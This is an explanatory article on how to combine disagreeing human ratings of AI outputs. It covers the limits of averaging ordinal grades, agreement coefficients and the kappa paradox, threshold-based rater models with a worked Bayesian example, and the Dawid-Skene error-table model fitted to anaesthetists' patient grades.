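# Pooling human ratings of AI outputs when raters use the scale differently and vary in reliability

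## How raters differ and what an average hides

Developers of AI systems ask people to grade the systems' outputs. A rater might read a chatbot's answer or a summary of a news article and choose a grade from a short list, such as bad, moderate effort or good. Developers use the grades to compare models and to train them towards answers people like. Several raters often grade the same item (the thing being rated) and disagree, so someone has to combine their grades into one verdict.

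*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes the standard protocol for judging generated text, which is to average each system's ratings across raters and rank the systems by those averages. Researchers in educational testing have long studied examiners who mark harshly or cautiously, and they built statistical models that estimate how each examiner uses the scale and correct for it. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue that people who evaluate AI should borrow those models, partly because their raters are often fewer, less trained and less motivated than professional examiners.

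### Grades are ordered labels

A grade such as "moderate effort" is an ordinal rating, meaning that it comes from an ordered list whose steps need not be equally large. "Good" is better than "moderate effort", which is better than "bad", but the grades don't show how much better. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could relabel a scale of 1 to 5 as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information.

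Changing the numbers assigned to grades can change which chatbot has the higher average, even when the numbers keep the grades in the same order. Suppose a rater grades one chatbot's two answers bad and good, and grades both of a second chatbot's answers moderate effort. If the three grades are coded 1, 2, 3, both chatbots average 2. With 1, 2, 7, the first wins by 4 to 2, and with 1, 6, 7, the second wins by 6 to 4. People who choose 1, 2, 3 are assuming, usually without noticing, that the step from bad to moderate effort is worth the same as the step from moderate effort to good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey in which 31 of 38 papers on generated text treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

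Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging grades can reverse a rater's true preference even when the rater sees the steps of the scale as equal. This can happen because each grade covers a range of qualities. Suppose a rater using a five-point scale rounds up to the next whole number. One system gives two answers worth 1.9 each, and both get a 2. Another system gives answers worth 1.1 and 2.1, which get a 2 and a 3. The second system has the higher average grade (2.5 against 2) but the lower average quality (1.6 against 1.9). Such a reversal can happen only when the two systems' true averages are within one point of each other, as they usually are when a new model is a modest improvement on the old one.

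Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Some hold that ordinary averages are robust enough when a questionnaire adds up answers to several related questions. For a single question, though, Syiem and Velloso find that researchers largely agree its grades should not be treated as measurements. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who works only with the averages has no sure way to tell when they are wrong. Averaging is about hardest to defend when there is only one question with three grades.

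The alternative is to assume that each item has a latent quality, a position on a continuous line that nobody observes directly. Each rater divides the line at points called thresholds. Three grades need two thresholds, one between bad and moderate effort and one between moderate effort and good. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, and different raters can put them in different places.

### Four sources of disagreement

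When each rater has their own thresholds between grades, raters can disagree in several ways. Severity is a tendency to grade low across all items. A severe rater's thresholds all sit higher up the line, so an answer that most people call "good" gets "moderate effort". Centrality is a tendency to keep to the middle grades, as when a rater on a seven-point scale uses only 3, 4 and 5. Extremity is the opposite, a tendency to favor the end grades. Inconsistency is random variation in a rater's grades, so that they call an answer good on Monday but would have called it bad on Tuesday.

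The fourth source of disagreement is the item itself, which can support more than one reasonable grade. For example, when a chatbot declines to name a drug dose, one careful rater may grade the reply good because it is cautious, while another grades it bad because it is useless. Researchers can tell this apart from carelessness by asking the same people to grade the same items twice. If raters disagree with one another but stick to their own earlier grades, *Consistency is Key* (2023) treats the disagreement as a likely difference of opinion.

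The first three are easy to confuse. Here four imaginary raters grade the same six answers, ordered from worst on the left to best on the right.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | bad | moderate | moderate | good | good |
| B (severe) | bad | bad | bad | moderate | moderate | good |
| C (central) | bad | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate | good |
| D (inconsistent) | bad | moderate | bad | moderate | good | good |

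B, C and D each differ from A on two answers, by one grade each time. B and C never put a worse answer above a better one, so their grades could be translated into A's with little loss if their thresholds were known. D put the second answer above the third, which no placement of thresholds can produce. In these models, consistency means how closely a rater's grades follow latent quality after allowing for that rater's own thresholds, so B is perfectly consistent despite being strict.

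Comparing the raters' averages would catch only B, at 1.67. The other three all average exactly 2.

### Mean, median and majority vote

Taking the mean assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, that raters share the same thresholds, and that their errors cancel out. The last assumption fails at the ends of the scale. If an answer is excellent, a rater's error can only lower its grade, so more noise moves the mean grades of the best and worst items further towards the middle. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, simulated this for experts who place political parties on a scale from 0 to 10. They drew 100 true positions, added each expert's errors, rounded the results and cut them off at the ends of the scale, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean was biased, and using twenty experts instead of five reduced the scatter but not the bias. The median recovered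 the true positions almost perfectly.

That result depends on the simulation's design, which spread the true positions evenly over the whole scale, so many lay near the ends, where the cut-off does the most damage. The median also has a weakness that matters more on a three-grade scale. It resists a lone outlier, but it reflects the thresholds of whichever rater is in the middle, so it is severe when two of three raters are severe.

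Majority vote discards even the order of the grades. If five raters answer bad, bad, moderate effort, good and good, the result is a tie between the two extremes. Voting works when raters' mistakes scatter and the right grade gets the most votes, and it fails when raters lean the same way. It also wastes information about raters' habits. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2013) studied crowdworkers who chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. One worker tended to pick the first sense of "help" when the true answer was the sixth. An analyst who knows about that habit can learn from the wrong answer, whereas a vote counts it as support for the first sense.

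All three methods weight every rater equally. A popular fix is to rescale each rater's scores to the same mean and spread, which can remove much of the difference in severity if the raters saw comparable items. Rescaling does not correct uneven steps between scale points, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, and it does not make an inconsistent rater's scores more reliable.

### What agreement statistics measure

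Most studies that use human ratings also report how well the raters agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they gave the same grade, or grades within one point of each other. Raters who give nearly everything the top grade will often agree by chance, so statisticians correct for this.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the two coefficients that matter most for ordered grades. Cohen's kappa compares two raters. If $P_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each dealt out the same mix of grades at random, then

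$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so a disagreement between "bad" and "good" counts as worse than one between "bad" and "moderate effort". Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. If the raters' grades differ by $D_o$ on average, and grades dealt out at random would differ by $D_e$, then alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

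Both can be low when one grade dominates, even if raters agree on most answers. Suppose two raters each sort 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and each rejects five, with no overlap. They agree on 90 answers. Chance alone would give agreement of $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is $(0.900 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05. Passonneau and Carpenter give the same arithmetic but call the 90% the annotators' accuracy, although the formula uses it as their agreement.

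Real ratings can combine high raw agreement with a low chance-corrected coefficient. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), human raters checked whether a chatbot had referred explicitly to a relationship between itself and the user. They agreed 95.57% of the time, with an alpha of 0.101. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11, although every pair of grades fell within one point and 78.6% matched exactly. This is usually called the kappa paradox. If nearly all the items get the same grade, the ratings contain very little evidence about which items are better, and the coefficient is low for that reason, not necessarily because the raters were careless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw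 agreement next to the corrected figures, which seems sensible.

Alpha and the share of sessions scored within one point can be compared only if they describe the same raters. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could stand in for human raters as an LLM judge, a language model used as a rater. Three people scored 209 recordings of a customer-support voice agent from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. For speech clarity, the paper reports an alpha of −0.15 and 90.9% of sessions within one point, and concludes that the human panel agreed on the vast majority of sessions but alpha did not reflect this.

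But the 90.9% compares Gemini with the mean of the three humans, while the alpha of −0.15 measures agreement among the humans. All three humans scored within one point of each other on only 50.7% of sessions. Their average scores for speech clarity were 3.74, 4.71 and 4.85, so one of them was about a full point harsher than the others. They also barely agreed on how to rank the sessions, with rank correlations between pairs of raters ranging from −0.05 to 0.12. Skewed grades may have lowered alpha further, but the low value also reflects real disagreement.

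The 90.9% figure is also less impressive than it looks. The human mean was 4 or higher in 185 of the 209 sessions, so a judge that gave every recording a 5 without listening would have come within one point of the mean in about 89% of sessions.

The same study shows the paradox more clearly in its ratings of how well the agent handled accents. The three humans were within one point of each other on 88.5% of sessions, but alpha was only 0.04 because their scores, which averaged 4.88 out of 5, barely varied.

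Even a well-chosen coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree or which of them is right. In the table of imaginary raters, weighted kappa (with squared distances as the penalty) is 0.75 both between A and B and between A and D. A and B differ in strictness, which can be corrected, while A and D differ by a random slip. Kappa is also symmetrical, so it would be the same if B had the thresholds everyone wanted and A were too lenient. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme example of two annotators who always answer a yes-or-no question wrongly and so agree perfectly. And because a coefficient is a single number for a whole batch of ratings, it doesn't help decide how good a particular answer is when two raters split over it.

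### Three estimates from one set of ratings

A rater model uses the same grades to estimate each item's latent quality, each rater's thresholds, and each rater's consistency simultaneously, because each estimate depends on the others. Judging whether a rater is severe requires some idea of how good the items were, and the only evidence of that is the grades the raters gave. The fitting procedure searches for the combination of values that makes the observed grades most probable or, in Bayesian versions, calculates how probable each combination is given those grades.

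*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) uses a simplified rater model that treats scores as plain numbers. Each score is the item's true quality, plus the rater's bias, plus a random error whose typical size is that rater's inconsistency. An erratic rater gets a large inconsistency value and therefore has little influence on the quality estimates, so nobody has to decide whether to exclude that rater. Ordinal models replace the single bias with thresholds, using the formula in the worked example.

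Not every model estimates all three. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates quality and severity but assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version that also estimates separate thresholds for each rater. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes generalised versions that drop the assumption of equal consistency.

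Besides a fairer score, the estimates provide the probability, given all the ratings, that an item's quality lies in a particular grade or range. Two answers with the same average rating can both be classed as moderate effort, one with near certainty and the other with a probability only slightly above one half.

The models need overlap, meaning items that more than one rater has graded. If nobody else grades any of a rater's items, low grades could come from a harsh rater or from poor answers, and the data cannot separate the two. But overlap shows only how raters differ from one another. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior* suggests fixing the scale by setting the average bias to zero, which is a convention and could be false. If every rater on a project is too generous to fluent answers, they will agree with each other, their estimated biases will be small, and the model will estimate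 high quality with high confidence.

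## Three raters and one answer: a worked example

In the usual model of a graded judgment, the rater forms an impression of the item, equal to its latent quality plus a random error, and then reports the grade whose thresholds enclose that impression. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's law of categorical judgment. *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* (Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues, 2021) builds on that law. *An alternative to traditional GPA for evaluating student performance* (Johnson, 1997) describes a related model for university marks, intended as a fairer basis for class ranks at Duke University than the grade average.

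Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, which explains how the Varieties of Democracy project combines experts' grades of countries. The probability that rater $j$ gives grade $k$ to an item of quality $z$ is

$$P(\text{grade } k \mid z) = \Phi\left(\frac{c_{jk} - z}{s_j}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{c_{j,k-1} - z}{s_j}\right).$$

- $z$ is the item's latent quality.
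- $k$ numbers the grades from the worst up, so bad is 1, moderate effort is 2 and good is 3.
- $c_{jk}$ is rater $j$'s threshold at the top of grade $k$. The lowest grade has no floor and the highest has no ceiling, so $c_{j0} = -\infty$ and $c_{j3} = \infty$.
- $s_j$ is rater $j$'s noise, the standard deviation of the errors in that rater's impressions. A consistent rater has a small $s_j$.
- $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve falls below $x$. For example, $\Phi(0) = 0.5$, $\Phi(1) = 0.84$ and $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$.

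The first term is the chance that the impression falls below the grade's upper threshold, and the second subtracts the chance that it falls below the lower one. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model. *Ordinal Modeling* (Betancourt, 2025) explains that the bell curve is partly a convenience, since freely placed thresholds can reproduce any mix of grades from almost any curve. The choice of curve matters when the analyst keeps a rater's thresholds fixed and examines how the mix changes from one item to the next.

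### The calculation

Suppose a chatbot's answer has a quality of −1 (bad), 0 (moderate effort) or 1 (good), each with a probability of one third before anyone grades it. Three raters grade the answer, and we assume for now that we know their thresholds and noise.

| Rater | Bad/moderate threshold | Moderate/good threshold | Noise | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | good |
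| B (strict) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | moderate effort |
| C (erratic) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | bad |

The mean and the median are both moderate effort. A probability model that assumes all three raters grade like A gives the same answer with 98% confidence.

To use what is known about the raters, take each possible quality in turn and ask how probable the three grades would be. If the answer is good ($z = 1$), then:

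- A says good with probability $1 - \Phi((0.5 - 1)/0.5) = 1 - \Phi(-1) = 0.841$.
- B says moderate effort with probability $\Phi((1.5 - 1)/0.5) - \Phi((0.5 - 1)/0.5) = \Phi(1) - \Phi(-1) = 0.683$.
- C says bad with probability $\Phi((-0.5 - 1)/2) = \Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$.

Multiplying the three gives 0.130. The other two rows of the table follow in the same way.

| True quality | A: good | B: moderate | C: bad | Product | Share of total |
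|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (bad) | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 0.599 | 0.000001 | under 0.01% |
| 0 (moderate effort) | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.401 | 0.0100 | 7% |
| 1 (good) | 0.841 | 0.683 | 0.227 | 0.1302 | 93% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each quality given the grades is its product divided by the sum of the products, 0.1402. The prior of one third is the same for every quality, so it cancels. The answer therefore has a 93% probability of being good, although only one of the three raters called it good.

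This comes from the ratios between the last two rows. A's grade is 5.3 times as probable for a good answer as for a moderate one. B's grade is 4.3 times as probable, so "moderate effort" from this strict rater is evidence that the answer is good. C's grade favors moderate, but only by 1.8 to 1. The combined odds are about 13 to 1 in favor of good.

Allowing for B's strictness alone, or for C's noise alone, would not have been enough.

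| What the model assumes | Good | Moderate effort |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters are like A | 1% | 98% |
| B is strict, but C is as consistent as A | 16% | 84% |
| C is erratic, but B has A's thresholds | 41% | 59% |
| B is strict and C is erratic | 93% | 7% |
| B is strict, and C is left out | 96% | 4% |

Leaving out C's grade raises the confidence that the answer is good by only three points, because the model gives that grade little weight. If C were as consistent as A, the same grade would count 118 to 1 against the answer being good, which would outweigh A's and B's grades combined.

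### What the 93% depends on

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the item's quality is given. If B had seen A's grade and adjusted it, B's grade would add no information, and the confidence should be 75%. Independence can also fail within one rater's work, as when an answer looks worse because the previous one was excellent. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* allows for this by letting a rater's bias on one item depend on the quality of the item just before it.

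The three-point quality scale also makes the result look more certain than it would in a real model, where quality can take any value. If the prior for the answer is a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same three grades put its quality at about 0.84 on average. The probability that its quality is above A's threshold for "good" is then only about 80%, because it can now fall just short of that threshold, and the probability that it is above B's is about 6%. A statement like "80% confident that this answer is good" therefore needs a reference rater whose threshold defines "good". Pemstein and colleagues use a typical rater, whose thresholds are the average across the whole project.

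The confidence for each item can guide where to collect more data. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many prompts had a success rate above a chosen level when a language model gives different outputs to the same prompt. At each step, they ran the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly across prompts. It gained little on a set of harmful requests where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt. Someone managing human raters could apply the same rule by sending only the doubtful answers to another rater.

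### Learning about the raters from their ratings

In practice nobody knows the raters' thresholds and noise in advance, but the grades provide evidence about them. The total of the product column, 0.1402, measures how well the assumed rater settings explain the three grades. If C were as consistent as A, the total would be only 0.0047, so the grades are about 30 times as probable if C is erratic. They are weaker evidence that B is strict, since they are only about twice as probable with a strict B as with a B who has A's thresholds.

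But we can't tell from one answer which rater is erratic. Suppose instead that C is consistent, A has noise of 2, and B is lenient, with thresholds at −1.5 and −0.5. The calculation is then a mirror image of the earlier one, so the three grades are exactly as probable as before, but the model now gives a 93% probability that the answer is bad. To distinguish the two explanations, we need other answers graded by the same people. If A and B consistently rank those answers in much the same order and C does not, the explanation with an erratic C becomes the more probable one.

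One way to fit the model is to alternate between items and raters. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013) do this in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*. Apart from some extra terms for difficult items and for raters who guess, their procedure repeats three steps:

1. For each grade, estimate the impression behind it. The impression has to lie between the thresholds for that grade, and it probably lies near the item's current estimated quality.
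2. Re-estimate each item's quality as a weighted average of the raters' impressions and the prior mean.
3. Re-estimate each rater's noise from the squared distances between that rater's impressions and the items' qualities.

If $x_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s estimated impression of item $i$, and the prior for quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second step is

$$\hat z_i = \frac{\sum_j x_{ij}/s_j^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/s_j^2}.$$

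Each impression has a weight of $1/s_j^2$, which is 4 for A and 0.25 for C, so C counts one sixteenth as much. (Pemstein and colleagues print a version with weights of $1/s_j$, which would make it a quarter. Their own assumption of normal errors implies the square. The slip does not affect their results, because their program works from the grade probabilities directly.)

Alternating is fast, but Lakshminarayanan and Teh's version treats uncertainty about items and uncertainty about raters as independent, which tends to make the results look more certain than they are. The two uncertainties are linked, because if C turns out to be reliable, the answer C called bad is probably worse than it seemed.

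The other approach is to sample everything jointly. A program draws many complete sets of values, each containing a quality for every item and thresholds and noise for every rater, and sets that are more probable given the grades turn up more often. Pemstein and colleagues run four sequences of 10,000 draws, discard the first 1,000 of each, and keep every twentieth set after that, which leaves 1,800. If the four sequences don't agree, they start again with longer runs. The confidence that an item deserves a particular grade is the share of the 1,800 sets that give it that grade. The sampling can take hours or days for a single survey question.

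Joint sampling carries uncertainty about the raters into the estimates for the items. Suppose that before seeing the grades, we thought C's noise was equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, and we knew everything else in the example. The grades are 30 times as likely if the noise is 2, so our confidence that the answer is good falls only slightly, from 93% to 90%. It could fall much further if we were unsure about several raters and they had graded few items in common.

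### Fixing the scale

Latent quality has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every quality and every threshold leaves all the differences $c_{jk} - z$ unchanged, so every grade keeps its probability. Multiplying every quality, threshold and noise value by 3 also preserves the probabilities, because the ratios of these differences to the noise stay the same. All these versions fit the ratings equally well, however many ratings one collects, so a fitting program can keep moving among them without converging.

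Analysts therefore fix the location and spread by convention. They often give the qualities a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Betancourt also describes anchoring a single item at zero. Lakshminarayanan and Teh instead fix every rater's thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and so on, which keeps the qualities on the same numerical scale as the grades. Because all raters share these thresholds, the model can give an erratic rater less weight but cannot correct for a strict one.

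The model must also set the scale's direction, because a scale that gives the best items the lowest values would fit the ratings equally well if every rater graded in reverse. Pemstein and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no rater systematically gives higher grades to worse cases. They consider this reasonable for experts on a country, but it is less safe for an anonymous rater, who may have misread which end of the scale is good.

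Betancourt points out another redundancy. A model with separate thresholds for each rater should not also have a severity term, because making a rater one unit more severe has the same effect as raising all of that rater's thresholds by one unit.

Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, simulated 20 raters who marked 50 students on 40 pass-or-fail tasks. The raters ranged from nearly random to highly consistent. A model that assumed all raters were equally consistent recovered the raters' severity almost perfectly, but it estimated the best student's ability at about 0.6 when the true value was 2.74. The paper describes this as compression of the ability scale.

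But the other students' estimates shrank by nearly the same factor, roughly four, so on average the students stayed in the same order. Most of the apparent error was just a change of unit. It also helped that every rater marked every student, so the unreliable raters affected everyone alike. When different people grade different answers, erratic raters affect only some of the answers and can change their order.

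### Pulling raters towards the group

Five grades from a rater are very little evidence about that rater's two thresholds and noise level, and estimates based on those grades alone can be absurd. Betancourt shows that when the lowest grade never appears in the data, the estimate of the threshold below which a rater would say "bad" can fall towards minus infinity. The grades would be almost equally probable whether that threshold was at −3 or −300.

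The remedy is to use a prior that treats each rater as similar to the others until the data show otherwise. Suppose the group's thresholds for "good" average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between raters. A new rater's few grades suggest a threshold of 1.5, with a standard error of 1. If we weight the group average by one over its squared standard deviation and the rater's own figure by one over its squared standard error, the weights are 4 and 1, and the combined estimate is 0.7. Once the rater has graded enough answers to bring the standard error down to 0.1, the combined estimate rises to 1.46 because the group average now has little weight.

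The same approach can steady noise estimates. Lakshminarayanan and Teh use a prior that works as though each rater had already graded a few extra items with typical errors. This prevents a rater who matches the others on two items by luck from looking almost perfect and dominating the result.

Pulling corrects too little for raters who really are unusual. If the new rater's threshold is in fact 1.5, the early estimate of 0.7 corrects for only a fifth of their extra strictness. How hard to pull is partly a matter of judgment. Pemstein and colleagues chose their setting after a lot of experimentation and call it "somewhat arbitrary". They see it as a compromise between letting raters differ without limit and assuming, as most expert surveys do, that they don't differ at all.

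There is evidence that pulling raters towards the group helps. In *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) simulated expert ratings under several assumptions about how experts behave. Models with this pull did about as well as the plain mean when the experts made small errors, and better when the errors were large. Models without it did poorly under most of the assumptions, as did the median, which had done so well in the simulation by Lindstädt and colleagues. Marquardt and Pemstein helped develop the Varieties of Democracy model, so they were partly testing their own method.

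### Why strictness and noise need different remedies

A strict rater such as B is better than A at telling excellent answers from good ones, but worse at telling moderate answers from bad ones. Suppose one answer has quality 1 and another has quality 2. A will probably call both good (84% and 99.9%), while B calls the first good 16% of the time and the second 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues make the same point about examiners, who separate students best near their own pass mark.

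Adjusting the thresholds cannot recover the information lost to C's noise. A project can give C's grades less weight and collect more of them, but it would take about sixteen independent raters like C to place a moderate answer as precisely as one rater like A. Clearer instructions or shorter sessions might reduce the noise. For B, the project could provide shared examples of answers on the line between two grades, or let the model correct B's grades without asking B to change.

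Noise can look like a habit, so telling the two faults apart requires comparison with other raters. C has the same thresholds as A, but calls a moderate answer "bad" 40% of the time, "good" 40% of the time, and "moderate effort" only 20% of the time. From these grades alone, C might seem to avoid the middle of the scale. A consistent rater with A's noise level and thresholds very close together, at −0.1 and 0.1, would grade moderate answers in nearly the same proportions. But that rater would call a good answer "good" 96% of the time, while C does so only 60% of the time.

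*A Bayesian Approach to Ranking and Rater Evaluation* (Cao, Stokes and Zhang, 2010) separately estimates each rater's bias, discrimination (how strongly the rater's scores respond to real differences in quality) and random measurement error. The threshold model uses a single noise value, $s_j$, for both discrimination and random error. A rater who barely notices quality and a rater who notices it but makes large mistakes therefore both get a high $s_j$, and their grades count for equally little.

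## Anaesthetists grading patients: a table of errors for each rater

The threshold model describes a rater's mistakes with a few numbers, while an older model allows any pattern of mistakes and estimates a full table of error rates for each rater. Dawid and Skene developed the older model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for errors in patient records, where several people may have judged the same patient and nobody knows who was right.

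In their example, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4, using the same standard form completed for each patient. The first anaesthetist read the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four read them once, for a total of 315 grades. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) refits the model to the same grades with Bayesian methods. The paper's software includes the grades, so readers can see how the model treats individual patients.

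### One table per rater

The model assumes that every patient has one true grade. It has no continuous quality and no thresholds. Each rater has a table, usually called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each possible grade for each true grade. The 1979 method produces this table for the first anaesthetist:

| True grade | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
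| 1 | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 88% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 56% | 44% |

This anaesthetist is reliable on the first two grades and tends to grade the other patients too low. The bottom row is based on only three patients, so it could easily be wrong.

### The EM algorithm

We could fill in the tables by counting if we knew the true grades. With the tables, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true grade. Since we know neither, the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts from a rough guess and alternates between these two steps.

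Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that item $i$ has true grade $k$, $\pi_k$ the share of all items with true grade $k$, and $\theta_{jkl}$ the probability that rater $j$ gives grade $l$ to an item of true grade $k$. Let $n_{ijl}$ be the number of times rater $j$ gave item $i$ grade $l$, and $I$ the number of items.

1. Start with the votes. If four of a patient's seven grades are 1 and three are 2, set $p_{i1} = 4/7$ and $p_{i2} = 3/7$.
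2. Estimate how common each true grade is: $\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i p_{ik}$.
3. Estimate each rater's table by counting, with every patient split across the rows according to $p_{ik}$:
$$\theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\, n_{ijl}}{\sum_i \sum_m p_{ik}\, n_{ijm}}.$$
4. Update each patient's probabilities, then rescale them to add up to 1:
$$p_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j \prod_l \theta_{jkl}^{\,n_{ijl}}.$$
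5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the values that make the observed grades most probable. It is sure in that no round makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Crowd-Kit, a software library for combining crowdworkers' labels, still uses the same alternation.

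Patient 7 shows what the tables add to a vote. The first anaesthetist gave this patient 1, 2 and 2, the second gave a 2, and the other three gave a 1. With the final tables, step 4 looks like this:

| | If the true grade is 1 | If the true grade is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Anaesthetist 1: 1, 2, 2 | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Anaesthetist 2: 2 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Anaesthetist 3: 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
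| Anaesthetist 4: 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Anaesthetist 5: 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Product | 0.00069 | 0.000013 |

The vote was 4 to 3, but the model gives a 98% probability that the true grade is 1. The last three anaesthetists rarely gave a 1 to a patient of true grade 2, so all three doing so for the same patient would be very unlikely.

### A rater who grades one step low

Suppose a sixth anaesthetist always grades one step too low, and gives a 1 when no lower grade exists. This rater's table would be:

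| True grade | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rater is wrong about every patient whose true grade is 2, 3 or 4, which is about 62% of patients by Pullin and colleagues' estimates of the grade frequencies. But given the table, a 2 from this rater always means a true grade of 3, and a 3 always means a true grade of 4, so for those patients the rater is as informative as someone who never errs.

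At the bottom of the scale, though, true grades 1 and 2 both come out as 1. No correction can separate them, so a 1 only narrows the true grade to those two. A rater's grades fully identify the true grades only if each true grade gets a different one. A rater who reversed the scale would meet this condition, because 1, 2, 3, 4 would become 4, 3, 2, 1.

### The price of a full table

With $K$ grades, a table has $K$ rows, each with $K-1$ free entries because the row must add up to 100%. That makes $K(K-1)$ numbers per rater. The threshold model needs $K-1$ thresholds and one noise value, so $K$ numbers in all.

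| Grades on the scale | Error table, numbers per rater | Thresholds and noise, numbers per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |

For the anaesthetists, the model estimates 60 table entries and three grade frequencies from 315 grades. That would be tolerable if the patients were spread evenly across the grades, but the 1979 method puts only three of them in grade 4. For each of four anaesthetists, the bottom row of the table is therefore estimated from only three grades.

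The number of entries is large because the model ignores the order of the grades. EM would give the same answer if the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 were relabeled C, A, D, B. It therefore has to estimate from the data, separately for each rater, that confusing 1 with 2 is more common than confusing 1 with 4. In a threshold model, a rater's strictness about the common grades can help predict how that rater will treat the rare ones, but this model estimates each row separately. It also can't order two patients within a grade, because the grade is all it estimates about a patient.

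A separate table of errors for each rater is useful when raters make mistakes that no set of thresholds can produce. A rater might swap two grades with similar names, or give the same grade whenever a form is hard to read. The table is also useful when the labels have no order, as with the dictionary senses that Passonneau and Carpenter studied. It can also describe the occasional rater who reads the scale backwards, whom the Varieties of Democracy model rules out by assumption.

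But like the threshold model, it can't detect when every rater has reversed the scale. Starting EM from the votes usually gets the direction of the grades right. For yes-or-no ratings, *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) fixes the direction by constraining the model so that every rater is more likely to answer yes when the true answer is yes than when it is no.

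Pullin and colleagues also tried a simpler table on the anaesthetists, with one accuracy for each true grade and all wrong grades equally likely. It takes four numbers per rater. They compared the two tables by how well each predicts the grades of a patient left out of the fitting. The full table scored −234.0 and the simpler one −245.7, where higher is better, and the difference of 11.7 has a standard error of 3.2. They write that the simpler table is slightly preferred, but these figures clearly favor the full one. This is probably because the anaesthetists' errors were mostly one grade off, a pattern the simpler table cannot represent. A threshold model, which they did not include in the comparison, can represent it and also takes four numbers per rater. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, Stan's guide to fitting such models, mentions the threshold model as a natural extension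 for ordered grades.

### How far to trust the confidence

The model's best guesses do well when the true answers are known. PyMC3's *The Dawid-Skene model with priors*, a software tutorial, uses 500 items in four classes, each labeled by five annotators. Majority vote got 464 right and the model got 479. One annotator was right about 93% of the time and the others between about 53% and 72%, so majority vote was no better than using the best annotator's labels alone. The model identified that annotator without using the true answers. The tutorial doesn't run the harder test of whether labels given a 90% probability were right 90% of the time.

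The original 1979 method seems to do badly on the anaesthetists' data. Pullin and colleagues pick out the five patients whose grades are least certain under their Bayesian fit. For four of the five, that fit and the 1979 method give different most probable grades.

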